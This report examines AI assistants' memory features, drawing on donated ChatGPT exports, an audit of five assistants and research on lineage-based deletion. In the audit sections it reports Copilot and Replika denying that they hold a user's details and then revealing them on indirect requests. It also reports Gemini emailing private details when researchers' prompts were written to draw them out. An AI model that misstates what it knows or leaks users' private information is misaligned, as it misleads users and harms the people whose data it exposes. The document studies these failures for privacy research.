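| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the model about 94% of the time, so the model's ratings deserve more trust than the labels for sensitive data. About 9% of the entries had little or no support, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these were false alarms, because GPT-4o couldn't see the files users had uploaded. Others were real errors of interpretation. For example, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user could have been buying a present for someone else.

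So the entries were mostly accurate, but that isn't much comfort to someone who didn't want them. "Dana has multiple sclerosis" would get the top rating. "Dana prefers cool destinations" might pass as a logical inference, although it gets the reason wrong.

The study covers only ChatGPT's older list of notes, but an extra experiment suggests that a broader system would store more personal detail. When open models imitating ChatGPT's memory writing processed every message, instead of only those ChatGPT had chosen, the share of entries containing personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The imitation was imperfect, so the small rise is only suggestive. OpenAI has since moved towards a broader system, with a summary that draws on all of a user's chats.

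### Twelve thousand memories from 766 people

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives a larger but rougher count. About 1,200 people donated their ChatGPT exports, and 766 of them had saved memories, 12,112 in total. The sample is more international than that of Dash and colleagues, with people from India, Brazil and Pakistan. It also has lighter users. Those with saved memories averaged 16 each, compared with 32 in the Dash sample.

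About 65% of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works, for example that they are learning Mandarin. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries; economic details, such as jobs and employers, in 5.8%; locations in 4.2%; and family details in 3.7%.

Garimella put 84 entries, from 46 people, in a "highly sensitive" group that included addiction, domestic violence and mental-health crises. That is 0.7% of the total. Dash and colleagues found 7%, but they used the definition in EU law, which protects any mention of a person's health, whereas Garimella was looking for the worst cases. One entry listed six psychiatric drugs with their doses. Another contained a database username and password that a student had typed in while asking for help with homework.

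More than a quarter of the people (205) had entries that identified someone else. ChatGPT had saved the names and ages of children, the employers of spouses, the behaviour of ex-partners and the opinions of coworkers. None of the four views of consent gives these people a say. Even if Dana approved every entry, excluded whole subjects or edited the list each week, ChatGPT could still have entries about her manager that the manager had no way of knowing about.

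Entries that look harmless individually can also identify a person when combined. Garimella had a model read the full lists of the 577 people with three or more entries. The model rated the risk of being identified as medium for 83% of them and high for 13 people, typically because the list combined a name with an employer, an occupation and a city. This is a weakness of per-item approval, since a person who accepts each entry separately never sees the combination.

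Garimella used GPT-5 to label the entries. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than ten dollars, and he calls it a first pass that may not be fully correct. He checked some entries himself, including those with medical records, but doesn't report how often the model agreed with human readers. The shares for common categories are probably about right. Rare categories are more prone to error, because wrongly flagging even half a percent of ordinary entries would produce about 60 false cases, compared with the 84 he found. The password and the drug list don't depend on the model's error rate, since he quotes from them.

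Garimella found signs of a user request in only 0.6% of entries, compared with about 4% in the smaller study. The smaller study's word search also catches "save" and "store" when users aren't talking about memory, so its figure could be too high.

### Planting 83 details in five assistants

Donated exports show what ChatGPT put on its list, but not what it can recall from elsewhere or whether deletion works. Testing this requires knowing exactly what the assistant was told. Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from diet and home address to illnesses, debts and drug use. They chose unusual values, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, so that an assistant couldn't easily guess them.

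The invented people then used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika on free accounts. In about 13 conversations each, they mentioned the details while asking for ordinary help, typing errors included. In a separate set of accounts, the same details arrived in pasted text that contained words like "remember." The researchers then tested what each assistant could recall in three settings:

- with all chats and memories kept
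- with the chats deleted but the memory store kept
- with both deleted, after a wait of 48 hours

In each setting they read the memory page if there was one, asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?"), and asked about each detail by name. They also made indirect requests, such as tasks the assistant could complete only by using a detail, and requests that pressured it to answer. They ran each test three times and used GPT-4.1 to compare the answers with the true values.

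Practical obstacles partly determined which products the study covered. Meta AI and Perplexity removed their long-term memory during the study, Grok blocked the researchers' automated browser, and Mistral's free plan allowed too few messages a day. As a result, the audit leaves out the only product on its original list that keeps memory off by default.

In the table, a detail counts as stored if, after the researchers deleted the chats but kept the memory store, it appeared at least once on the memory page or in an answer to a general or specific question. The visibility gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of details an assistant revealed when asked about each one and the share on its memory page. Post-deletion leakage is the share of test questions for which the assistant still revealed the detail after the researchers deleted everything they could.

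| Assistant | Stored, ordinary chats | Stored, pasted text | Visibility gap, ordinary chats | Visibility gap, pasted text | Mean post-deletion leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | 31.3 points | 34.9 points | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 59% | about 47% | 9.6 points | 28.9 points | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | 34.9 points | 18.1 points | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | 30.1 points | 42.2 points | 3.7% |
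| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | 0 points | 3.6 points | 2.1% |

In the audit, ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 details from ordinary chats, including 91% of those about health, without being asked. Only 7% of entries in the donated exports were specially protected, but that is a share of everything ChatGPT saved. The audit measured how much of the sensitive information in people's chats ChatGPT could later recall. Somebody who mentions an illness once among a thousand messages about spreadsheets will have hardly any health entries in their list, but ChatGPT may still remember the illness.

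A low total doesn't guarantee discretion. Claude stored the fewest details from ordinary chats, but they included every financial one.

Pasted text with cue words raised storage in ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as in Copilot and Claude. Claude kept no names, phone numbers or other identifiers from ordinary chats but kept half of them when they came in pasted text. Replika stored less when text was pasted this way, and all these figures come from only a handful of accounts.

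### What the memory pages left out

The audit's summary gives the visibility gap as about 20%, which understates it. Counting how many of the 83 details each method revealed after ordinary chats gives a better idea of its size.

| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
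| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

On average, the memory pages showed 17 details, about half as many as the 35 the assistants recalled when asked specific questions.

ChatGPT revealed 26 details in response to the general question that OpenAI suggests to users. That was fewer than the memory page showed and less than half of what ChatGPT revealed when the researchers asked about each detail separately. To find the rest by asking, a user would have to know what to ask about, and few would think to ask about a detail like "Dana prefers cool destinations."

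An assistant's denial that it knows something is poor evidence that it has forgotten it, as the participant who asked about a phone number in the FENCE study suspected. Copilot said it didn't have one user's date of birth when the researchers asked for it directly, then supplied it in response to an indirect request. Replika did the same with some health details.

Claude's page did best, with a gap of zero, but it was still incomplete. The page and the specific questions each produced 21 details, and the two sets differed. The total was 26, so Claude revealed at least five details that its page didn't list.

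The size of the gap is uncertain for the other products. Gemini's memory page scored zero because, in June and July, it listed only what users had asked Gemini to save. The new Memory summary would presumably score better, but nobody has published a test of it yet. Copilot's page was empty after the ordinary chats but listed 33 details after the pasted text, probably because Copilot treated the cue words as requests to save.

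An assistant can reveal a memory to other people even if the user can't see it. Gemini was the only assistant in the audit that would send an email by itself. With memory on, and with prompts that the researchers wrote to draw details out, it included the targeted detail in the email in 31.9% of cases. It disclosed each of 59 details at least once, including a home address, the names of relatives and an operation after a miscarriage. A user who had checked Gemini's page beforehand would have found nothing there to delete. The prompts were manipulative, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary emails.

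### What came back after deletion

The mean leakage figures combine tests that gave very different results. They include both direct questions and indirect requests, on accounts with ordinary chats and accounts with pasted text. Direct questions are closest to what a user would try, so the next table shows how often they revealed a detail when only the chats were gone, and then after the researchers had also deleted the memory store.

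| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Deleting both saved memories and chats in ChatGPT reduced leakage by only a quarter in one set of accounts and by well under half in the other. A user who then asked about a particular detail would have got it back more than a quarter of the time, more often than the 17.8% average suggests. The details that came back included ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and an estrangement from parents, all of which are hard to guess. Replika still revealed mental-health details in about 69% of the relevant tests after ordinary chats and in all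 of them after pasted text.

In Copilot's two sets of accounts, deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text, although Copilot had stored far more from the pasted text. Microsoft may have changed something between the tests, or the deletion may have gone through for one set and stalled for the other. The average of 10.4% describes neither result, so it doesn't show that Copilot's deletion works moderately well.

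Gemini's results suggest that deletion takes time. The researchers couldn't find the option to delete all of Gemini's memories, so they followed Google's alternative instructions and deleted the chats, as they had in the earlier setting. Direct questions revealed details in 10.3% of answers in the earlier setting and in none in the later one. The researchers describe the 48-hour wait as part of the deletion test, so the most likely explanation is that Gemini took a day or two to process the same deletion. If so, some of Gemini's "hidden" memory in the earlier tables was information it was still deleting, and the visibility gap reported for Gemini is too large.

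Claude's measured leakage after ordinary chats is too small to distinguish from grading error. Claude appeared to reveal a detail in 0.6% of answers, but GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, disagreed with human readers on 1% of the 500 answers that the researchers used to check it. The audit's statement that all five assistants leak after deletion is therefore supported for Claude only in the accounts with pasted text, where the rate was 5%.

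The audit is also smaller than its total of 3,800 conversations makes it seem. All of them concern two invented people, and the researchers asked about the same details repeatedly, so one account that behaved oddly could shift a product's score a great deal, as may have happened with Copilot. The accounts were free, and paying users may have a different kind of memory. Each invented person also disclosed 83 details in about 13 conversations, far more than most people would tell an assistant in so short a time.

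Two further problems could make the leakage look worse than it was. First, some details, such as having a partner, are easy to guess, even though the researchers tried to choose unusual ones. Asking the same questions on a fresh account that had never been given the details would show how often an assistant guesses correctly. Second, the questions can reintroduce a deleted detail. If an assistant names the illness in an answer, that detail is now in a new chat. Unless the researchers cleared those chats between their three rounds, one leaked answer could have led to others.

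I doubt that either problem accounts for ChatGPT's result. ChatGPT is unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis by luck, and a deleted detail has to leak once before a new chat can contain it. ChatGPT's rates were also similar in the two sets of accounts, at 26.7% and 28.3%, and Replika's were lower but similar to each other. A larger study may find different percentages, but it would probably still find that ChatGPT and Replika revealed deleted information two days later.

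### Two days and thirty days

When the audit was starting in June 2026, OpenAI's help page already warned of slow deletion and 30-day logs, and the company hadn't promised to complete deletion in two days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, but the company schedules its permanent deletion within 30 days and may keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Anthropic also allows itself up to 30 days to remove deleted conversations from its back-end systems.

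Most of these periods limit how long copies are stored, not how long the assistant can use them. Engineers can keep a debugging log that the model can't access. So the 30-day periods explain why the information still existed after 48 hours, but they don't fully excuse ChatGPT for repeating it. If Dana deleted her diagnosis on Friday and shared her screen with a colleague on Monday, she would care far more about whether the assistant used the diagnosis than whether a log still contained it.

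Microsoft publishes a more useful deadline for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version, which the audit didn't test. It says that if a user deletes every chat that mentioned something, then within seven days no trace of it will remain in the details Copilot draws from chat history. Because the deadline applies to the assistant's memory, an outsider could check it.

Repeating the audit after 30 days would show whether deletion is slow or has failed. If ChatGPT's leakage fell to the level of a fresh account, deletion would work, only late, and OpenAI's main fault would be letting the assistant keep using information the company had already agreed to delete. OpenAI could fix that by blocking the information immediately and showing users when the deletion was complete. If ChatGPT still revealed the colitis on day 31, delay would no longer explain it, and the most likely cause would be a summary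 or other derived memory that the delete buttons don't reach. Replika's result would be harder to judge against a promise, because Jarin and colleagues found its policy unclear about how long it keeps memories.

The repeat would need separate accounts for each checking date, perhaps days 2, 7 and 31, because checking an account on day 2 could put the details back before day 31. It would also need more than two invented people, some paid accounts, and at least two identical runs of Copilot.

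Claude would need to be tested again. The audit ended in July, and Anthropic's deadline for exporting the old version of memory fell in September, so the researchers probably tested the old version, which removed a deleted chat from memory within 24 hours. They deleted the memories as well as the chats, so repeating the test on the new version might again find little leakage, but a user who deletes only the chat would now be less protected than under the old version.

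Even a score of zero on day 31 would show only that the assistants had stopped using the information. An auditor would need access to a company's servers and backups to find out whether the company had erased it.

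## Deleting everything derived from a disclosure

An assistant can bring back a deleted fact after the message that stated it is gone, because its own replies may be enough to infer it. In August 2026, Ohrimenko told Gemini "I live in Paris," then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether she could swim there and which museums to visit. She deleted four messages, which included every mention of Paris, but Gemini's remaining replies still named the Seine, the Louvre and two other museums. She then asked for help answering a job advertisement that included a question about the applicant's preferred city, and Gemini wrote that it was Paris.

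A search for "Paris" would have found nothing left to delete. The software needs a record of what each memory was derived from, which most memory pages don't show.

### The messages that a disclosure influenced

The application assembles the context for every reply, so it can record which messages the model received each time. Ohrimenko builds her definition of deletion on that record. If a message was in the context, the reply may contain something from it. Influence also passes along a chain: if the model saw message A when it wrote B, and saw B when it wrote C, then C may contain something from A. The message dependence set of a message m, written Dep(m), contains m and everything the chain reaches:

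Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

Deletion is correct if it removes all of Dep(m) and leaves every other message alone.

In her worked example, the user and the model take turns in a conversation of eight messages. The user starts with "I live in Paris."

| Reply | Messages in its context | Must it go with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
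| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

Deleting message 1 therefore also deletes messages 2, 4 and 8. Messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 stay.

A short context doesn't remove the problem. Ohrimenko repeated the conversation with a model that received only the five latest messages. Message 1 was no longer in the context for the last reply, but that reply still depended on the user's location because message 4 had carried it forward.

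This definition puts "Dana prefers cool destinations" in the dependence set because the saved diagnosis was in the context when the model wrote that entry. The assistant's draft of the email to Dana's manager belongs there too, although it doesn't mention her illness. Under this definition, an output depends on everything in the model's context, whether or not the model used it. Ohrimenko accepts this strictness for sensitive information, and suggests that other applications could follow the chain for only a few steps or estimate which messages affected a reply.

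### DeLLM

In an ordinary chatbot the strict definition would delete almost everything. Most products include the previous exchange in each new context, so every reply depends on the one before it, and removing the first message would remove the whole conversation. Ohrimenko's prototype, DeLLM, handles each message separately:

1. It searches its store for up to five past messages that resemble the new one.
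2. It sends those and the new message to a language model that has no other memory.
3. It saves the new message and the reply, and records a link to the reply from every message in the context.
4. When the user asks to delete something, it finds the matching messages, follows the links forward and deletes everything it reaches.

She tested this with two sets of invented facts. One described 100 people in ten short statements each, and the other described fictitious authors at greater length. After asking each system to delete certain facts, she asked it questions about those facts. The table shows how often each system still answered correctly.

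| System | People, GPT-4.1 nano | People, GPT-5 nano | Authors, GPT-4.1 nano | Authors, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full history, asked to forget | 96% | 98.5% | 70% | 95% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Model with no memory | 1% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 35% |

DeLLM did about as well as guessing on the questions about the authors. A model that had never received the facts got about a third of them right (bottom row). Ohrimenko also searched DeLLM's store and found no answers left. Asking an ordinary model to forget had very little effect. With GPT-5 nano, correct answers about the authors rose from 89% to 95% after the request, possibly because the request repeated the facts just before the questions.

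Deletion did not damage DeLLM's answers about the facts it was supposed to keep. With its five-message contexts, DeLLM lost some accuracy on conversations between real people, answering 79% and 69% of questions correctly with the two models, compared with 84% and 76% when the models were given the full history. On the longer author descriptions, DeLLM did better than the models given the full history.

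The obvious alternative is to delete whatever resembles the user's request. On 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko loosened the similarity threshold until this method deleted the targeted information as thoroughly as DeLLM did. It also deleted so much else that accuracy on the facts it should have kept fell from 100% to 25.8%.

These tests suit lineage well because each request repeated the exact statement to remove. A real user might say "forget where I live," and the software would have to work out which messages that covers. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of such plain-language requests with 1,742 questions, found that the information remained retrievable afterwards. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the software proposes to delete, with reasons, before deleting it. Dana could then copy her email draft before it is deleted, and she would learn that the entry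 about cool destinations existed.

### Summaries that outlive their sources

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a surviving summary reveals about a deleted message. They ran two copies of an agent for each secret code. One copy received the code, summarized its records and then deleted the original message. The other went through the same steps without receiving the code. With the main model tested, one direct question recovered the code from the first copy about two thirds of the time and never from the second. The audit of five assistants had no such comparison.

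The summaries in this test joined the old records word for word, so it is no surprise that they still contained the code. A harder version is more telling. The store held only the three parts of a code in separate records, and the agent had the rule for putting them together. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the software instead removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. (The researchers also found that scoring can hide a leak. If a reply contained the secret in a format the scoring program didn't expect, the program counted it as a successful deletion.)

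*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion with summaries written by language models, as they are in real products. When the software deleted only the original text, the secret was still recoverable from a summary in about 20% of cases, about as often as with no deletion. It became unrecoverable when the software rewrote the summary from cleaned text, dropped the summary, or replaced the secret with a "redacted" marker. The test used 50 conversations, and the secrets were random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. Software can easily find and replace a string like that, but Dana's diagnosis could appear in a summary as "her condition" or "the reason she works from home on Thursdays."

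### What stays in the files

A store can pass all these tests while the deleted text remains on the disk. Ameur and colleagues, who had found that Mem0's code copies deleted text into a history table, ran the library to test this. They gave it six messages, two of which contained secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They then searched for memories about the topics to be forgotten and deleted all three matches. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files. The history table had kept the deleted text by design, and the database file that holds the embeddings had kept it too. In a longer run with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history table after 20 deletions.

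Clearing everything was not reliable either. Mem0's changelog lists a fix for a reset command that had dropped the history table but left old messages behind.

Embeddings have a similar problem. Many search indexes mark a deleted embedding so that it no longer appears in results but leave its numbers in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reconstructed deleted records from such files in about 31 milliseconds each, at close to the best quality its method could reach.

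Deletion is more likely to fail when memories are kept in separate stores. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with memory loss that first kept its records, embeddings and relationships in three different systems. Each deletion had to succeed in all three, and if one failed, the deleted memory could reappear from that system. The team merged everything into a single database, which makes deletion consistent but doesn't remove the memory from existing backups.

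### Destroying a key instead of a record

If a company encrypts a record and later destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable, including backups and any copies the company can't find or overwrite. But if each record has its own key, destroying the key to Dana's message would leave the summary readable.

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of whatever the model saw when it wrote that memory. For Dana it would work like this:

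1. Linera holds one master secret. When Dana mentions her illness, the software gives her message a random label and computes the message's key from the master secret and the label.
2. The model writes "Dana has multiple sclerosis." Linera records everything in the model's context, including Dana's message, as the parents of this entry.
3. Linera computes the entry's key from the keys of all its parents and a value for the entry's own label. Without every ingredient, nobody can compute the key.
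4. On Tuesday the model writes "Dana prefers cool destinations" with the saved fact in its context. The key to the new entry therefore depends on the key to the saved fact, which depends on the key to Dana's message.
5. Dana asks the assistant to forget the message. Linera alters the master secret so that it can no longer produce the key for that one label.
6. The message, the saved fact and the note about cool destinations all become unreadable at once, in the database and in every backup. Linera doesn't have to locate any of them.

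In symbols, a derived memory with parents 1 to m has the key

k = HKDF(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ … ‖ kₘ ‖ F(S, t))

where S is the master secret, t is the memory's label, F turns the two into a random-looking value, ‖ joins values end to end, and HKDF is a standard function for making keys.

Step 5 depends on arranging the possible keys as a tree. The master secret is at the top, and a one-way function turns each value into two values on the level below, until the bottom level holds one value per label. Suppose there are eight labels and Linera has to forget label 3. It computes and keeps the value above labels 5 to 8, the value above labels 1 and 2, and the value for label 4. It then destroys the top of the tree and everything on the path down to label 3. It can still compute the other seven keys, but not the key for label 3, because the function can't be reversed. Linera's real tree has 32 levels, so each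 deletion adds at most 32 short values to the master secret.

No copy of the old master secret can remain. Backing it up every night with the database would undo the protection, so Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in a sealed file or in hardware made for storing keys.

Researchers tested Linera by planting 71 secrets, such as a door code and a building manager's name, in ten long conversations. A seven-billion-parameter language model wrote memories from the conversations, and the researchers then asked each system to forget the 71 messages containing the secrets. Their simulated attacker had every file and the current keys.

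| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| One key per record, or one per group of sessions | 67 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar items in the context as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting everything in the context as parents | 0 |

Encryption with separate keys protected the original messages but hardly helped, because the model had copied the exact secret into another memory in 60 of the 71 cases. For the 13 secrets in the third row, only the topic leaked, such as the fact that the user had a new door code. These leaks happened because the model had used a message that the similarity measure missed.

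The zero follows from the design. Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who steals the storage after the deletion request learns nothing useful from it, provided the standard encryption methods are secure. The test therefore mainly checks that the program works as designed, and the measurements of the guarantee's trade-offs are more informative.

### How much else disappears

If everything in the context counts as a parent of a new memory, many memories depend on any one message. In a run with a smaller model, forgetting a single message erased 58 derived memories on average, out of 967.

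A simple formula predicts the losses. A memory written from f turns survives only if the user deletes none of them. If the user deletes a random share p of all turns, each turn survives with probability 1 − p, so the memory survives with probability (1 − p)^f. For p = 1%:

- with 4 turns, 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, so the user loses about 4% of such memories
- with 130 turns, 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27, so the user loses about 73%

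The researchers compared the formula with two ways of writing memories. In one, the model summarizes each session and is also given earlier memories, so a new memory inherits all the turns those memories came from. In the other, the model extracts facts from four turns at a time and is given nothing else.

| Way of writing | Average turns behind a memory | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Measured loss at 10% |
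|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions plus earlier memories | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 32.7% |

Putting 181.5 directly into the formula gives a loss of 84%, more than either figure in the table. The predicted loss is lower because the researchers applied the formula to each memory separately and then averaged the results. Some memories have far fewer turns than average behind them, and those survive much more often.

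Assuming random deletion also tends to overstate the damage when windows are small. Someone who wants an assistant to forget an illness will usually delete turns that are close together. Deleting ten neighbouring turns damages three or four windows of four turns each, whereas deleting ten random turns would probably damage ten windows.

Ameur and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler is to rewrite the lost memories from the messages that remain. They scored the assistant's answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answers. Deleting 1% of turns cut the session-based memory's score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the memories of the affected sessions brought it back to 27.9. This took 19 minutes for all ten conversations on one graphics processor. Even after a 10% deletion, when no derived memory survived, rewriting restored the score to 27.3.

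The other remedy is to write from small windows. This scored 31.8 before any deletion, better than the session summaries, and 30.7 after a 1% deletion. The improvement may be partly due to the small models in these tests, which lose details when they summarize a long session. Small windows led the model to copy secrets word for word more often, in 68 of 71 cases instead of 60, so a provider that adopted them without tracking lineage would make leaks more likely.

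Each remedy works only in products that suit it. Mem0's model sees the last ten messages each time it extracts facts. When the researchers added Linera to Mem0, forgetting the two secret messages left only 1 of the 11 memories readable, and only 3 of 130 in the longer test run.

ChatGPT's rewritten summary draws on far more turns. If it draws on a thousand, the chance that a random 1% deletion removes none of them is about 1 in 23,000, so it would need rewriting after practically every such deletion. OpenAI already rewrites it regularly, so this is less daunting than it sounds. But the software would have to start again from the remaining chats, because an old summary could carry the diagnosis into the new one. Ding and colleagues found little in OpenAI's public documentation about how deletion affects what ChatGPT has derived.

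### Secrets that other messages imply

Lineage finds what the model wrote from a disclosure, but not other things the user said that point to the same fact. Ohrimenko gives the example of someone who says "I live in Paris" and, separately, that they usually run beside the Seine. The model wrote neither message, so lineage doesn't link them.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, built a benchmark around this problem. It contains 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations, each running for one to three months and averaging 2,893 turns. For every secret, the researchers marked the messages that state it outright and the smallest sets of other messages that together imply it. A deletion succeeds if it removes every message that states the secret and at least one message from each of those sets. If X is the set of deleted messages, D the set of messages that state the secret, and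 S any of the sets that imply it:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to forget that the finance chief's wife owns a firm the user's company hired. One message states this, and seven others relate to it.

| Step in the reasoning | Messages that establish it |
|---|---|
| The company hired Arden Advisory | 1 (a contract), 2 (a note that Ravi, the finance chief, hired Arden) |
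| Nina Shah owns Arden | 3 (a company filing), 4 (a letter from Nina as owner) |
| Nina is Ravi's wife | 5 (a dinner the couple host), 6 (an anniversary booking) |
| Ravi Shah is the finance chief | 2 (the same note), 7 (a staff list) |

Anyone whose messages cover every step can work out the secret. Message 2 covers two steps, which messages 1 and 7 together also cover. There are eight sets that reveal the secret with no unnecessary messages. Each contains either message 2 or both messages 1 and 7, plus one of messages 3 and 4 and one of messages 5 and 6.

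If the software deletes the statement itself and messages 1 and 3, the remaining messages 2, 4 and 5 still imply the secret. If it instead deletes the statement and only messages 5 and 6, it breaks all eight sets, because no remaining message shows that Ravi and Nina are married.

Finding the right two messages is hard because messages about a dinner or a staff list don't resemble the request. In one test, the software collected the 20 messages most similar to the request, and a language model picked ten to delete. It deleted messages 1 and 3, among others, but the secret remained. When the software collected 50 candidates, the model deleted messages 5 and 6, which removed the secret.

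Zhang and colleagues measured success by asking a multiple-choice question through the assistant's normal search, which shows what the assistant still brings up. They also gave the same model every surviving memory related to the secret, which shows what can still be inferred from the store. The results below are for a store that keeps messages word for word and writes no summaries, across four language models.

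| What the software deleted | The assistant still brings up | The store still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–95% | 100% |
| The statement and everything derived from it | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages most similar to the request | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| The same, plus ten messages that a model chose from 20 | 8–11% | 41–46% |

After the most careful cleanup, this assistant would nearly always seem to have forgotten the secret when a user tested it, but more than two in five secrets could still be recovered from its memory store. Across all five memory designs, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable after that cleanup. The remaining failures came mostly from the search, whose list of 20 candidates included only about half of the relevant messages. In three of the designs, deleting all 20 still left 43% to 72% of a subset of the secrets recoverable. Letting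 the model choose from 60 candidates, while still deleting at most ten, reduced recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points.

The higher figures assume a reader who already has the right messages. A thief with two years of chats would have to find them first, but software that rereads old chats to update a summary of the user may well bring them together, so the measure is plausible. It is less clear how common such trails are in practice. The researchers designed about eight supporting messages and 16 sets for every secret, and many things people regret telling an assistant probably leave fewer traces. They also tested only cleanup that reuses an assistant's existing search. They suggest that software could follow names from one message to the next, which would connect the dinner to the firm in the example, but they haven't tested this.

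Better cleanup would also risk deleting information the user still needs, such as the dinner date when they only want to hide who owns the firm. In three of the memory designs, on average about six of the ten messages the model chose to delete were unrelated to the secret.

### Photographs

Pictures can also imply a deleted fact, and a text search won't find them. In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) invented profiles of people with facts and matching images, then deleted selected facts and every image linked to them. One deleted fact was "prefers warm tropical waters for diving." A model that can read images still inferred this preference from the person's remaining pictures, which were linked to other facts but included a diving watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast.

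| What the model received after deletion | Deleted facts recovered, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Another person's images | 0.3% |
| The person's remaining images | 12.0% |
| The text of the person's remaining facts | 18.3% |
| The remaining images, after a model had removed suspicious ones | 2.0% |

Of the facts that leaked through images, 47% did not leak through the remaining text, so checking only the text would have missed them. Having a model check the images cut the leakage to a sixth, but the model also flagged 21% of the images that the person had not asked to delete. A provider that automatically deleted every flagged image would remove about a fifth of the person's other photographs to hide a few facts, so it would probably do better to show the user the list first.

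When Wang and Zhang ran the whole procedure through Mem0, the model recovered 16.3% of the deleted facts. That figure may include facts recovered from text that Mem0 failed to delete. The profiles and most of the images were synthetic. Stock photographs gave a similar result, 10.6%, but a real photo library might contain far more connections than 14 pictures chosen to illustrate a profile.

### What no storage method can reach

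Ameur and colleagues prove that everything in the store that a deleted message influenced is among that message's descendants, provided that Linera records everything the model saw. A tool that reads the store without going through Linera would break that condition. Their proof also identifies three things that no store design can remove.

Some information arrived separately from the disclosure, such as the clinic's reminders in Dana's Gmail. MemCut and MemLeak show how hard it is to find all of this information.

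Another is anything that left the system before the request, such as an email that mentioned Dana's diagnosis.

Linera also leaves the list of parents unencrypted, because the software needs it to compute keys. After a deletion, someone with the files could still see that a message had existed and how many memories came from it, though not what it said. The researchers leave that problem for later work.

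The third is whatever the model's weights already contain. Removing information from the weights isn't enough by itself either. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six models after researchers had tried to remove certain answers from their weights. In five of the six, adding a persistent memory brought some of those answers back.

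## Deletion after a model has been trained on conversations

Suppose Dana's provider has deleted her diagnosis from its memory store, along with everything derived from it. If the company had already trained a model on her conversations, the deletion would not change the model's weights. The company's remaining options depend mainly on whether she asked for the deletion before or after the training.

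### How a remembered detail reaches the weights

When a company fine-tunes a model on conversations, the model predicts each next word of a chat, and the software compares the prediction with the word that really follows. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned." The error for one word is

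ℓ = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If p is 1%, the error is about 4.6, and if p is 50%, it is about 0.7. The software changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this over millions of sentences.

Dana's diagnosis can enter the training data through Monday's chat and, in ChatGPT, through the saved memory. It can also enter through a later chat, which is easier to overlook. If the assistant answered Tuesday's holiday question with "since heat can make MS worse, consider Norway," Tuesday's chat contains the diagnosis even though Dana never mentioned it there. Deleting Monday's chat wouldn't remove Tuesday's from the training data.

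According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on the whole conversation, but not on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless somebody copies it into the chat. Anthropic doesn't list Claude's memory topics among the data it may use, although a reply that draws on them is part of the conversation. Google may use the content it collects from Gemini, including chat summaries and "personalized insights", to improve its models. The same applies to memories imported from another assistant, so Dana could move her history from ChatGPT to Gemini and make it available for training at a second company.

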